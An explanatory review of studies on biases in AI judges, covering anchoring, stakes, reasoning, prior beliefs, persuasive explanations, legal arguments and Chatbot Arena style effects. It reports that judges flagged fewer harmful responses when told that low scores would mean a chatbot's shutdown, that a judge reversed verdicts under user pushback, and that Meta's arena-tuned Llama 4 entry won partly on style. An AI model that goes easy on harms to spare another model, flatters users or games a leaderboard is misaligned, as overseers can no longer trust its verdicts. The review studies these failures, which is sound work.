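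In a further test, judges had the option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini, at least, had often detected a conflict that it did not mention without this option.

The judges relied on the documents, but they seem to have treated resemblance as evidence of replacement instead of weighing the content. Every updated document that they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements when the title stayed nearly the same and 7 of 15 when it changed, while Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15. Relying on resemblance works well for RFCs but might fail for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original.

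### Warnings and stakes elsewhere

A warning did less to counter the influence of earlier grades. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, they told the judges that the text was a revision and gave a previous score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. This lowered seven judges' scores, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

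The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score and the revision history. On the one summary they used for this test, the history still lowered the score by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. However, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. The same instruction worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 messages for a compliance system. Without the instruction, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was there.

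Shah and colleagues told judges why the record might be wrong, while Kapetanovic and colleagues only told GPT-4.1 to ignore the history. That could explain the different results, though the judges and tasks also differed.

Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict is the nearest counterpart to giving it a personal stake. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether 1,520 chatbot responses were safe. In an added sentence, they told the judges either that low scores would lead to the chatbot's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. If judges took more care because of the stakes, they should have flagged more of the harmful responses, especially when told that high scores would lead to a release.

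AI judges mostly flagged fewer responses when told that their scores would have consequences. The largest change in 72 comparisons was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses to one set of prompts when consequences weren't mentioned and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. This change probably overstates the typical effect because it was picked as the largest, but 58 of the 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change.

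The judges also became less likely to flag safe responses. On the same set of prompts, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses without a warning about consequences and 7.3% with one. A judge that flags fewer responses, both safe and unsafe, has raised its threshold for objecting, which is different from examining the responses more closely. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it gives a verdict, but a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in its reasoning. Writing the explanation after the verdict may therefore not fully explain why judges in the label studies didn't mention the cues.

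These stakes concerned the chatbot's future, and a threat of shutdown gives a judge a reason to be lenient rather than accurate. By contrast, students in the exam experiment had a reason to get the answer right. A fairer test would tell a judge that someone will check its verdict, or that an error will harm a user, and then measure whether it gets better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Reasoning, distraction and model size

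Ability has closer counterparts in models than motivation does. The cleanest comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did with Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 79% on a difficult set of chat comparisons and from 77% to 96% on mathematics and coding.

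The researchers also added cues to the comparisons and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. For every cue, the verdict stayed the same more often on average with reasoning.

| Cue | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
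| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding in the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The smallest gain was for the author's name, and in the difficult chat comparisons consistency under that cue fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. The study doesn't report how often the model changes its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Both modes involved some random sampling, so part of the gain may come from steadier verdicts rather than less attention to the cue. Still, accuracy and consistency rose together, as they would if the model gave more weight to quality relative to cues.

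In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared non-reasoning models with reasoning models from the same families. They paired DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.3-70B with a version that had learned to reason from R1's output. In one test, the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the worse answer. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, accuracy fell by 33 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 21 for R1, and by 37 points for Llama and 28 for its reasoning version.

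The paper concludes that reasoning gave no protection on these preference sets, but its figures show smaller losses for the reasoning model in both families. Reasoning wasn't the most important difference, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7 points. The results are also noisy. With no cue added, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on chemistry questions was 76% in one experiment and 95% in another.

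When the prompt falsely credited a wrong answer to an expert source, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 27 points in mathematics and 18 in history, while the accuracy of R1, the reasoning model, fell by 3 and 17. This pattern fits the idea that extra reasoning helps only where the judge has the ability to use it. A judge can work out a mathematics answer, but it can't reason its way to a historical fact it never learned. The Llama models fit less neatly, because the reasoning version lost more accuracy than the original in three of the four subjects, including mathematics.

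Reasoning may also create a new cue. When Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, DeepSeek's models became more likely to choose the second. The phrase imitates how these models reason before reaching a conclusion, so they may have treated the second answer as the result of further thought. Step-by-step prompts had mixed effects on the preference for markdown and padding, but prompting is a weaker way to increase reasoning than using a model trained for it.

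Distraction is harder to reproduce with models. In experiments on people, a distracting task makes it harder to think about any of the arguments, so strong messages lose some of their advantage over weak ones. Wang and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to one answer, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend." On one preference set, average accuracy fell by 18 points when the sentence was attached to the better answer, but rose by 9 when it was attached to the worse one. A real distraction should lower accuracy in both cases. The sentence seems to have acted as a cue against whichever answer it was attached to. The fifty abstracts that DeepSeek-V3.2 received in the study of research ideas came closer to a real distraction.

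Larger models are generally more accurate judges, but not necessarily less sensitive to cues. In the Qwen3 study, reasoning raised accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons by only 2 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compared with 14 for the 1.7-billion model and 19 for the 4-billion one. The smallest model apparently lacked the knowledge to benefit. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues tested Llama models with earlier scores, the 3-billion model lowered its ratings by 0.25 points, the 8-billion model by 0.01 and the 70-billion model by 0.03. The Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

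### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run the full 1981 design, which varies quality, a label and elaboration together, on a learned judge. Jayarao and colleagues included most of these elements, but they measured accuracy without cues and consistency with them. They didn't report the effect of a label relative to the effect of quality, so that ratio remains unknown.

The equivalent test of motivation is also missing. Gupta and colleagues varied the stakes and the quality of the responses but did not vary a cue, and their stakes gave the judges no particular reason to be accurate. The document study came closest, because it varied the facts, the record and the warning. But its record never wrongly listed a valid document as replaced, and it did not vary how much the judges reasoned.

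## Whether the better argument wins: prior beliefs and plausible wrong explanations

Most of the experiments so far changed a cue and left the arguments alone. Changing the arguments tests the other half of the central route, whether a judge's verdict follows the quality of the reasons. The simplest version compares better and worse cases for the same conclusion, and strong LLM judges do fairly well at it. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches that people had already rated for their quality as opening speeches in support of a topic. The speeches came from expert debaters, an IBM debating system and several cruder programs. Every speech supported its topic, so a judge could not prefer one to another on the same topic just by agreeing with its conclusion.

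When the researchers averaged the ratings by the source of the speeches, the ratings from five of the strongest judges correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.92. The judges were harsher than people on weak speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert debaters about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave speeches by the 2019 model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The expert speeches were probably also more fluent and better organized, so these correlations don't show how much the arguments mattered.

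### Claims a model already believes

Judges do much worse when an argument leads to a conclusion they reject. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested 15 models with ConvinceQA, a dataset of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about social groups. The arguments range from a single unsupported sentence to a well-made case, and the models rated each one's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

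In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, since neither contains a reason. Across the harmful claims, negating the claim raised a model's average rating by 0.78 points (Qwen3-4B) to 2.56 points (Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B). Most of the models were small or old, but the increase was still 2.51 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. In the most extreme cases, a bare assertion that matched a model's stance scored 6 or 7, while a well-made argument for the opposite stance scored 1 or 2.

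A model asked to rate persuasiveness might be predicting how many readers would believe the claim, which would explain a low score for the bleach cure. The researchers therefore tried four prompts, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed, and the gap remained under all four. Telling the models to set agreement aside made the gap larger in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would widen the gap about half the time by chance, so this result doesn't show that the instruction backfired.

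Results on a second dataset, RevealQA, are harder to explain as a preference for true statements. The dataset contains sentences that differ only in the social group they name. Gemma 2 9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, although the two are equally true and equally unsupported. Zahraei and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training data. One widely used dataset has 42 examples that teach a model to refuse claims of white superiority and none about claims of Black superiority, so a model may learn to associate the words "white people" with harmful claims.

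To test whether beliefs cause the ratings, the researchers invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained one version of the open model OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticized him. In the version trained on praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. The average changes were smaller. Praise raised the ratings of positive statements by about 1.2 points and lowered those of stronger negative arguments by about 1.1. Criticism raised the ratings of negative statements by 1.3 points and lowered those of positive ones by 1.7.

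The model couldn't have had an earlier opinion of Anvik, so the training must have caused these changes. But a model that has learned from a thousand documents that a man is smart has some reason to believe it, and it may still treat truth as part of persuasiveness. The researchers' conclusion that the model wasn't tracking the truth therefore doesn't follow. The training was also extreme, with 40 passes through the documents in one case and 500 in the other, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about beliefs that a model picks up in ordinary training.

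Zahraei and colleagues also looked for the stage of training that produces the gap by comparing three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3. The first was trained to imitate example answers. The second was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third was trained further on tasks with checkable solutions.

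| Claims | After imitation | After DPO | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.97 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
| Misinformation | 2.44 | 3.29 | 3.14 |

Most of the gap was already there after the first training stage (about 74% of it for misinformation and 81% for harmful claims), and DPO widened it further. The researchers single out DPO as the stage that amplifies the gap and the training data as its root cause, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, because each stage changed both.

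### Biased thinking in people

People also rate arguments by whether they agree with them. In two experiments with 840 British adults, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found that people who read the same arguments about immigrants rated the ones that matched their own attitudes as stronger. The human raters who gave both bleach sentences a 1 had an easier task, since it is easy to see that a single sentence contains no evidence.

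Persuasion researchers call this biased elaboration. A person thinks about the arguments, but objections come to mind more easily for one side and supporting thoughts for the other. Unlike in careful weighing, the person's attitude tilts the result. A biased thinker should still find a strong argument for the disliked side better than a weak one for that side, whereas someone who relied only on whether an argument agreed with their own view would hardly notice the difference.

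The models' written reasons suggest that both things happen. Eight models gave reasons for rating bare assertions 5 or higher, and in 12% of these cases the model credited the assertion with support it didn't contain. One model called "Vaccines do not cause autism" persuasive, citing studies by the National Academy of Sciences that the sentence never mentions. This resembles biased elaboration, since the belief changed what the model found in the argument.

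In the other 88%, the model identified the lack of evidence but still gave the sentence a high score, often because the claim was generally accepted. Here the model assessed the argument correctly, but this had little effect on the score, so agreement worked more like a cue. That reading assumes the written reasons reflect how the model reached its score, which the studies of labels give reason to doubt.

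Asking for explicit reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. In versions of the test that used fact-checking, essay grading and debate judging, it increased the bias in 40% of conditions. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, OLMo-3 favored the one on the true side by 0.36 points without explicit reasoning and by 2.86 points with it. Its reasoning cited factual accuracy, a criterion that suits other tasks but not this one.

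A judge's prior beliefs are irrelevant when it grades rhetoric, but it should use what it knows when it grades correctness. In the fact-checking test, the researchers counted it as a failure when a model disregarded an authoritative-looking document that supported a false claim, though doing so might help a user who wanted to know whether the claim was true.

### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

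A judge with a firm and accurate belief has some protection against false arguments. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested judges that have to look at the evidence to tell whether an answer is right. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often mislead models, and got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models were then shown each image and question and judged whether the answer was correct.

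The judges saw each answer both on its own and with an explanation of 80 to 100 words. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with its answer, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and time pressure.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
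| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Explanations with more persuasive rhetoric didn't mislead the judges more; the correlation across the 41 techniques was zero.

Judges who saw an explanation rejected fewer answers, both wrong and correct. They may have become worse at telling the two apart, or just more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory can separate these possibilities.

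### Leniency and discrimination

The theory assumes that a judge forms an impression of how correct an answer looks and accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Correct answers look better on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Two numbers describe the judge:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here hits are the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and false alarms are the share of wrong answers it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. d' ("d-prime") measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, and it is 0 if the judge can't tell them apart. c measures how strict the judge is, and a negative c means the judge leans toward accepting.

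Suppose that without explanations, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.282 and −0.524, which gives a d' of about 1.81 and a c of about −0.38. With explanations, it accepts 97% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The z values are then 1.881 and 0.253, so d' falls to 1.63 and c falls to −1.07, which means the judge has mainly become more lenient.

That leniency can still lower the judge's accuracy, which falls from 80% to 68.5% if half the answers are correct. With the same d' of 1.63 but a threshold halfway between the two groups, the judge would be right about 79% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, and a stricter one could recover it.

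Cai and colleagues found much the same pattern. Explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and lowered it in 12 of the 14 judges. Average d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows for a modest gain or loss. For example, when given a plain justification, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 82% of wrong answers, up from 59%, and 95% of correct ones, up from 79%. Average accuracy across the judges fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could have missed the change.

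In terms of the scoring rule used earlier, an explanation seems to add a similar amount to an answer's score whether or not the answer is correct. This matters most when a judge grades answers one at a time. If it compares two answers with equally plausible explanations, these increases should roughly cancel. But an answer with an explanation would have an unfair advantage over one without.

The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected slightly more wrong answers when given explanations. For the main results, the researchers ran every judge at its lowest reasoning setting. Explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

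### What the judges checked

Two control conditions show that the judges responded to what the explanations said, and that an explanation had to support the answer to persuade them. Generic text about "key visual elements" that could have accompanied any answer made judges very slightly stricter (c rose by 0.08). An explanation written for a different question made them much stricter (c rose by 0.95), and they rejected 54% of correct answers.

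Most judges apparently didn't check the explanation against the image. An explanation for a wrong answer has to misdescribe the image or draw a bad inference from it, so a careful judge can find an error. If the judges had looked for these errors, d' should have risen clearly. Luna's d' did rise, by 0.50 with plain justifications, but it also rose by 0.29 with the generic text, so checking the explanations can't account for all of the gain.

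The judges sometimes accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, their own answers were right 93% of the time. They rejected deliberately wrong answers to these questions 84% of the time when the answer came without an explanation and 77% when it came with a persuasive one. This drop is smaller than on the main set, as one would expect if explanations matter most when a judge is unsure.

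In a separate test, 12 judges decided whether an answer named the right object in a picture, and they accepted more wrong answers when a box marked the object named. They rejected 73% of wrong answers shown alone, 57.5% of those shown with a plain justification, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around that object. People in the Google DeepMind study became more accurate when they saw the relevant evidence beside a claim, but these judges may have treated the box as confirmation that the answer was right.

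Cai and colleagues also tested ways to help ten of the judges resist persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative in accepting answers raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by about a quarter, and telling them to answer the question first raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. This instruction targets leniency but doesn't give the judge any new way to find errors.

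### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

More capable judges sometimes become stricter when they see how a model reached its answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges either an answer alone or the answer with the full reasoning that produced it. They conclude that the reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can partly use it as evidence.

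Signal detection suggests a different interpretation. The table applies the two formulas to the researchers' results for 500 factual questions, of which the small model Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Each cell lists two numbers, first for the answer alone and then for the answer with its reasoning.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
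| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84% when it saw the reasoning. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would have gained accuracy by rejecting more answers. None of the three judges got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The declines in d', which measures this ability, may be due to chance, since only 116 of the answers were correct.

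The stronger judges may have treated expressions of doubt in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as "Maybe the answer is 1958", as signs that the answer could be wrong. The polished explanations in the image study contained few such doubts. Tu and colleagues also report that reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, made all the judges more likely to accept wrong answers.

In a further experiment, the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all judges became more likely to reject the answer. False statements in the same places increased this effect. The researchers attribute the increase to lost accuracy, and it does show that judges give some weight to whether statements are true. They attribute the effect of the irrelevant facts to lost fluency, but that effect is harder to interpret because irrelevant facts also make the reasoning worse.

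### Judges of hard legal cases

Legal disputes test AI judges on questions where neither answer is clearly wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument for each side and decided who should win.

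Each advocate argued both sides of the cases equally often on average, so a judge that ignored the arguments should have let each advocate win about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that result:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. An advocate that wins 75% of the time gives a p of 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90%. An advocate's skill can therefore decide a close case.

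A judge can have a low persuadability score and still be easily swayed. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, was among the least persuadable judges when given both sides. But when given only an argument against its initial verdict, it reversed that verdict 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It seems to have been swayed by any argument, so two opposing arguments canceled out. In the scoring rule, its weight on argument quality was small.

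In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget decided against its original verdict in 11% of trials when the opposing argument was part of the prompt. When the same argument came as a user's reply to Claude's verdict, it switched in 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, which human raters sometimes reward.

In one experiment, advocates received a summary of the arguments from the real case, which was meant to separate legal content from rhetorical form. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should close the gap between them and stronger advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, a model with the summary argued against the same model without it. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins from 51–49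 to 68–32. Content therefore has some effect, but most of the gap between advocates remained after they received the same points.

In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were also more persuadable in American cases than in Irish ones. Models know more American law, so knowledge may help them recognize good legal arguments. But there were only five cases per country, so the difference could also come from the particular cases.

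Judges differed in whether they favored the side with more arguments. Gemini 3 Pro, with a small reasoning budget, chose that side only 43% of the time, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose it 59% of the time. However, arguments were hard to count. Two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 texts, and the study relied on Claude's counts. Advocates that make more arguments may also differ in other ways that judges like or dislike.

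Reversing the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, but order did not cause all of these changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed in 11% of trials. Even without any arguments, it gave its usual verdict only about 90% of the time, so two runs in the same order could disagree about as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent without arguments, and its verdict changed in 16% to 18% of trials, so order probably affected its verdicts.

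Suttle and Lillis are cautious about which kinds of argument work. Submissions that relied mainly on a law's purpose lost more often than those that relied on its text. But advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. In that case, the weak position explains both the choice of argument and the loss. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content matters but that they can't say how much relative to form.

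It is also unclear whether the AI judges preferred the better arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Like the judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest. The judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The judges were apparently responding to something the graduates didn't consider important.

### When a false argument persuades

In the original experiments, an argument counted as strong if it prompted favorable thoughts, so a convincing false argument can count as strong. Someone who thinks about such an argument and accepts it has taken the central route. To decide whether a judge reasoned badly in accepting it, we need to know what the judge could have checked.

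A judge that never learned a historical fact and can't look it up makes a reasonable mistake when it accepts a coherent argument based on a false version of that fact. The image judges' mistake was less reasonable, because they had the evidence and could often answer the question themselves. They checked whether the explanation supported the answer, which is part of evaluating an argument, but most seem not to have checked whether the explanation was true. This looks like central processing that stopped too early. Chaiken's theory would say they stopped because a coherent explanation made them confident enough.

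It is also possible that the judges used coherence as a cue and accepted whatever sounded right without evaluating the reasons. One could test this by changing a single detail in the explanation of a correct answer so that it contradicts the image but reads just as well. A judge that checks the reasons should be less likely to accept the altered explanation, while a judge that relies on coherence should be about as likely to accept it as before. The false statements that Tu and colleagues inserted come close to this test, but they were side remarks that the conclusion didn't depend on.

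A judge that accepts false explanations has the opposite problem from one that gives no credit to good arguments for conclusions it rejects. Telling a judge to rely on its own knowledge might help with the first problem but make the second worse. That instruction would suit a judge that checks answers about medical images, but not one that grades students on how well they argue an assigned side of a debate.

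## Public votes: Chatbot Arena, Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type a question, read two answers and vote for the one they prefer. Unlike most of the judges discussed so far, they get no instructions about what to assess. They know what they wanted from an answer, which paid raters have to guess, but nobody asks them to check whether the answers are true.

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 under the research organization LMSYS, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. The site picks two models and labels their answers "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then chooses A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards sees the models' names. Hiding the names keeps a developer's reputation from influencing the vote. The site also discards conversations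 in which a visitor tried to make a model identify itself. These account for less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

To turn votes into ratings, the site uses the same Bradley-Terry formula that trains reward models, but gives one number, β, to each model instead of a score to each answer:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B)

A regression finds the β values that make the recorded votes most probable. The published ratings are these values, rescaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But experts may like the same presentation as everyone else, so this agreement doesn't show that voters judge substance.

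### Adjusting for length and markdown

By August 2024, some of the ranking's organizers found it odd that GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smaller model, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown lists, headings and bold passages.

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

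Each z compares the two answers on one feature, f:

z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation

Dividing by the total makes the comparison proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot if the other answer has 20 tokens and for almost nothing if it has 500. Each γ is the weight of one feature. The regression estimates these weights and the ratings together from the votes.

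| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% better odds of winning. That raises an even chance to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. Each markdown feature adds only 2% or 3% to the odds. The markdown coefficients are much larger when the regression leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more markdown, so the coefficients then include part of the effect of length.

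The next table shows how the adjustment changed the ranks of some well-known models. Models could share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

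The top-ranked model, a newer GPT-4o, stayed first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the full adjustment left its overall rank unchanged and moved it from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

LMSYS called length the dominant factor, but adjusting for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further in the rankings than adjusting for length alone did. A coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a feature, while a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its answers are on that feature and how close its competitors' ratings are.

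### What the adjustment cannot separate

The regression resembles the scoring rule r = a × quality + b × cue, with γ in place of b, but it contains no measure of quality. The β term covers everything voters like about a model apart from the four features. We can therefore estimate how much length counts but not how much correctness counts, so we can't tell which of the two routes voters mostly take.

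The adjustment may also remove real quality. Each model has its own β, so a model that is both better and wordier than the rest doesn't automatically raise the length coefficient. The regression can estimate that coefficient from battles in which the same models wrote longer or shorter answers than usual, but those longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can make it more accurate. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length and then deduct it from the score of any model that regularly shows its steps.

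Suppose a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than a rival's, and it wins 60% of their battles. The adjustment lowers its expected share to 54% and its rating lead from 70 points to 27. The lower figures are fairer if the extra length is padding, but the higher ones are fairer if it consists of explanations that users needed. The votes would be the same in both cases, and LMSYS acknowledged that finding out would take randomized trials.

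In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether adjusted rankings agree better with other tests of ability. They used about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. Comparisons with external benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better, so the researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

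They also found a pattern that the elaboration likelihood model would predict. Bold text, which voters can see at a glance, was less strongly associated with winning when the user had continued the conversation for several turns, while the association for vocabulary variety, which voters notice only by reading, was about the same in short and long conversations. People who continue a conversation may read more closely, but they choose whether to continue, so they may also differ from other voters in other ways.

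The coefficients also vary between groups of voters and models. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a blind arena for models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. In the first round, the coefficient for lists was 0.294, and its margin of error excludes the 0.031 from 2024. The coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first round and practically zero in the second, though both rounds had only around a thousand votes.

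The regression leaves out many aspects of style. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each answer's tone into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for model, length and formatting made the difference much smaller, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. Emojis made almost no difference.

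Even these labels don't fully separate tone from content. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a curt answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. The answer says seven when she has one, so a voter could have rejected it for being wrong. The example of a very negative tone is a blunt but correct reply to a nonsensical question, and very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Neither adjustment accounts for agreement with the user or for confident wording, which made paid raters miss factual errors.

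### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the score put that version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model that developers could download was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

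LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder.

LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A Meta spokesperson called it "a chat-optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena" (repeated in The Technology Express). The dispute was mainly about disclosure, because Meta had labeled its entry as experimental and the rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

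The thirty-place difference overstates the effect of style. Many of the models have similar scores, so a moderate drop in points can move a model down many places. The two versions may also have differed in substance, since training a model for conversation can make its answers more helpful as well as more cheerful. However, the experimental version dropped when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so presentation probably explains some of its lead.

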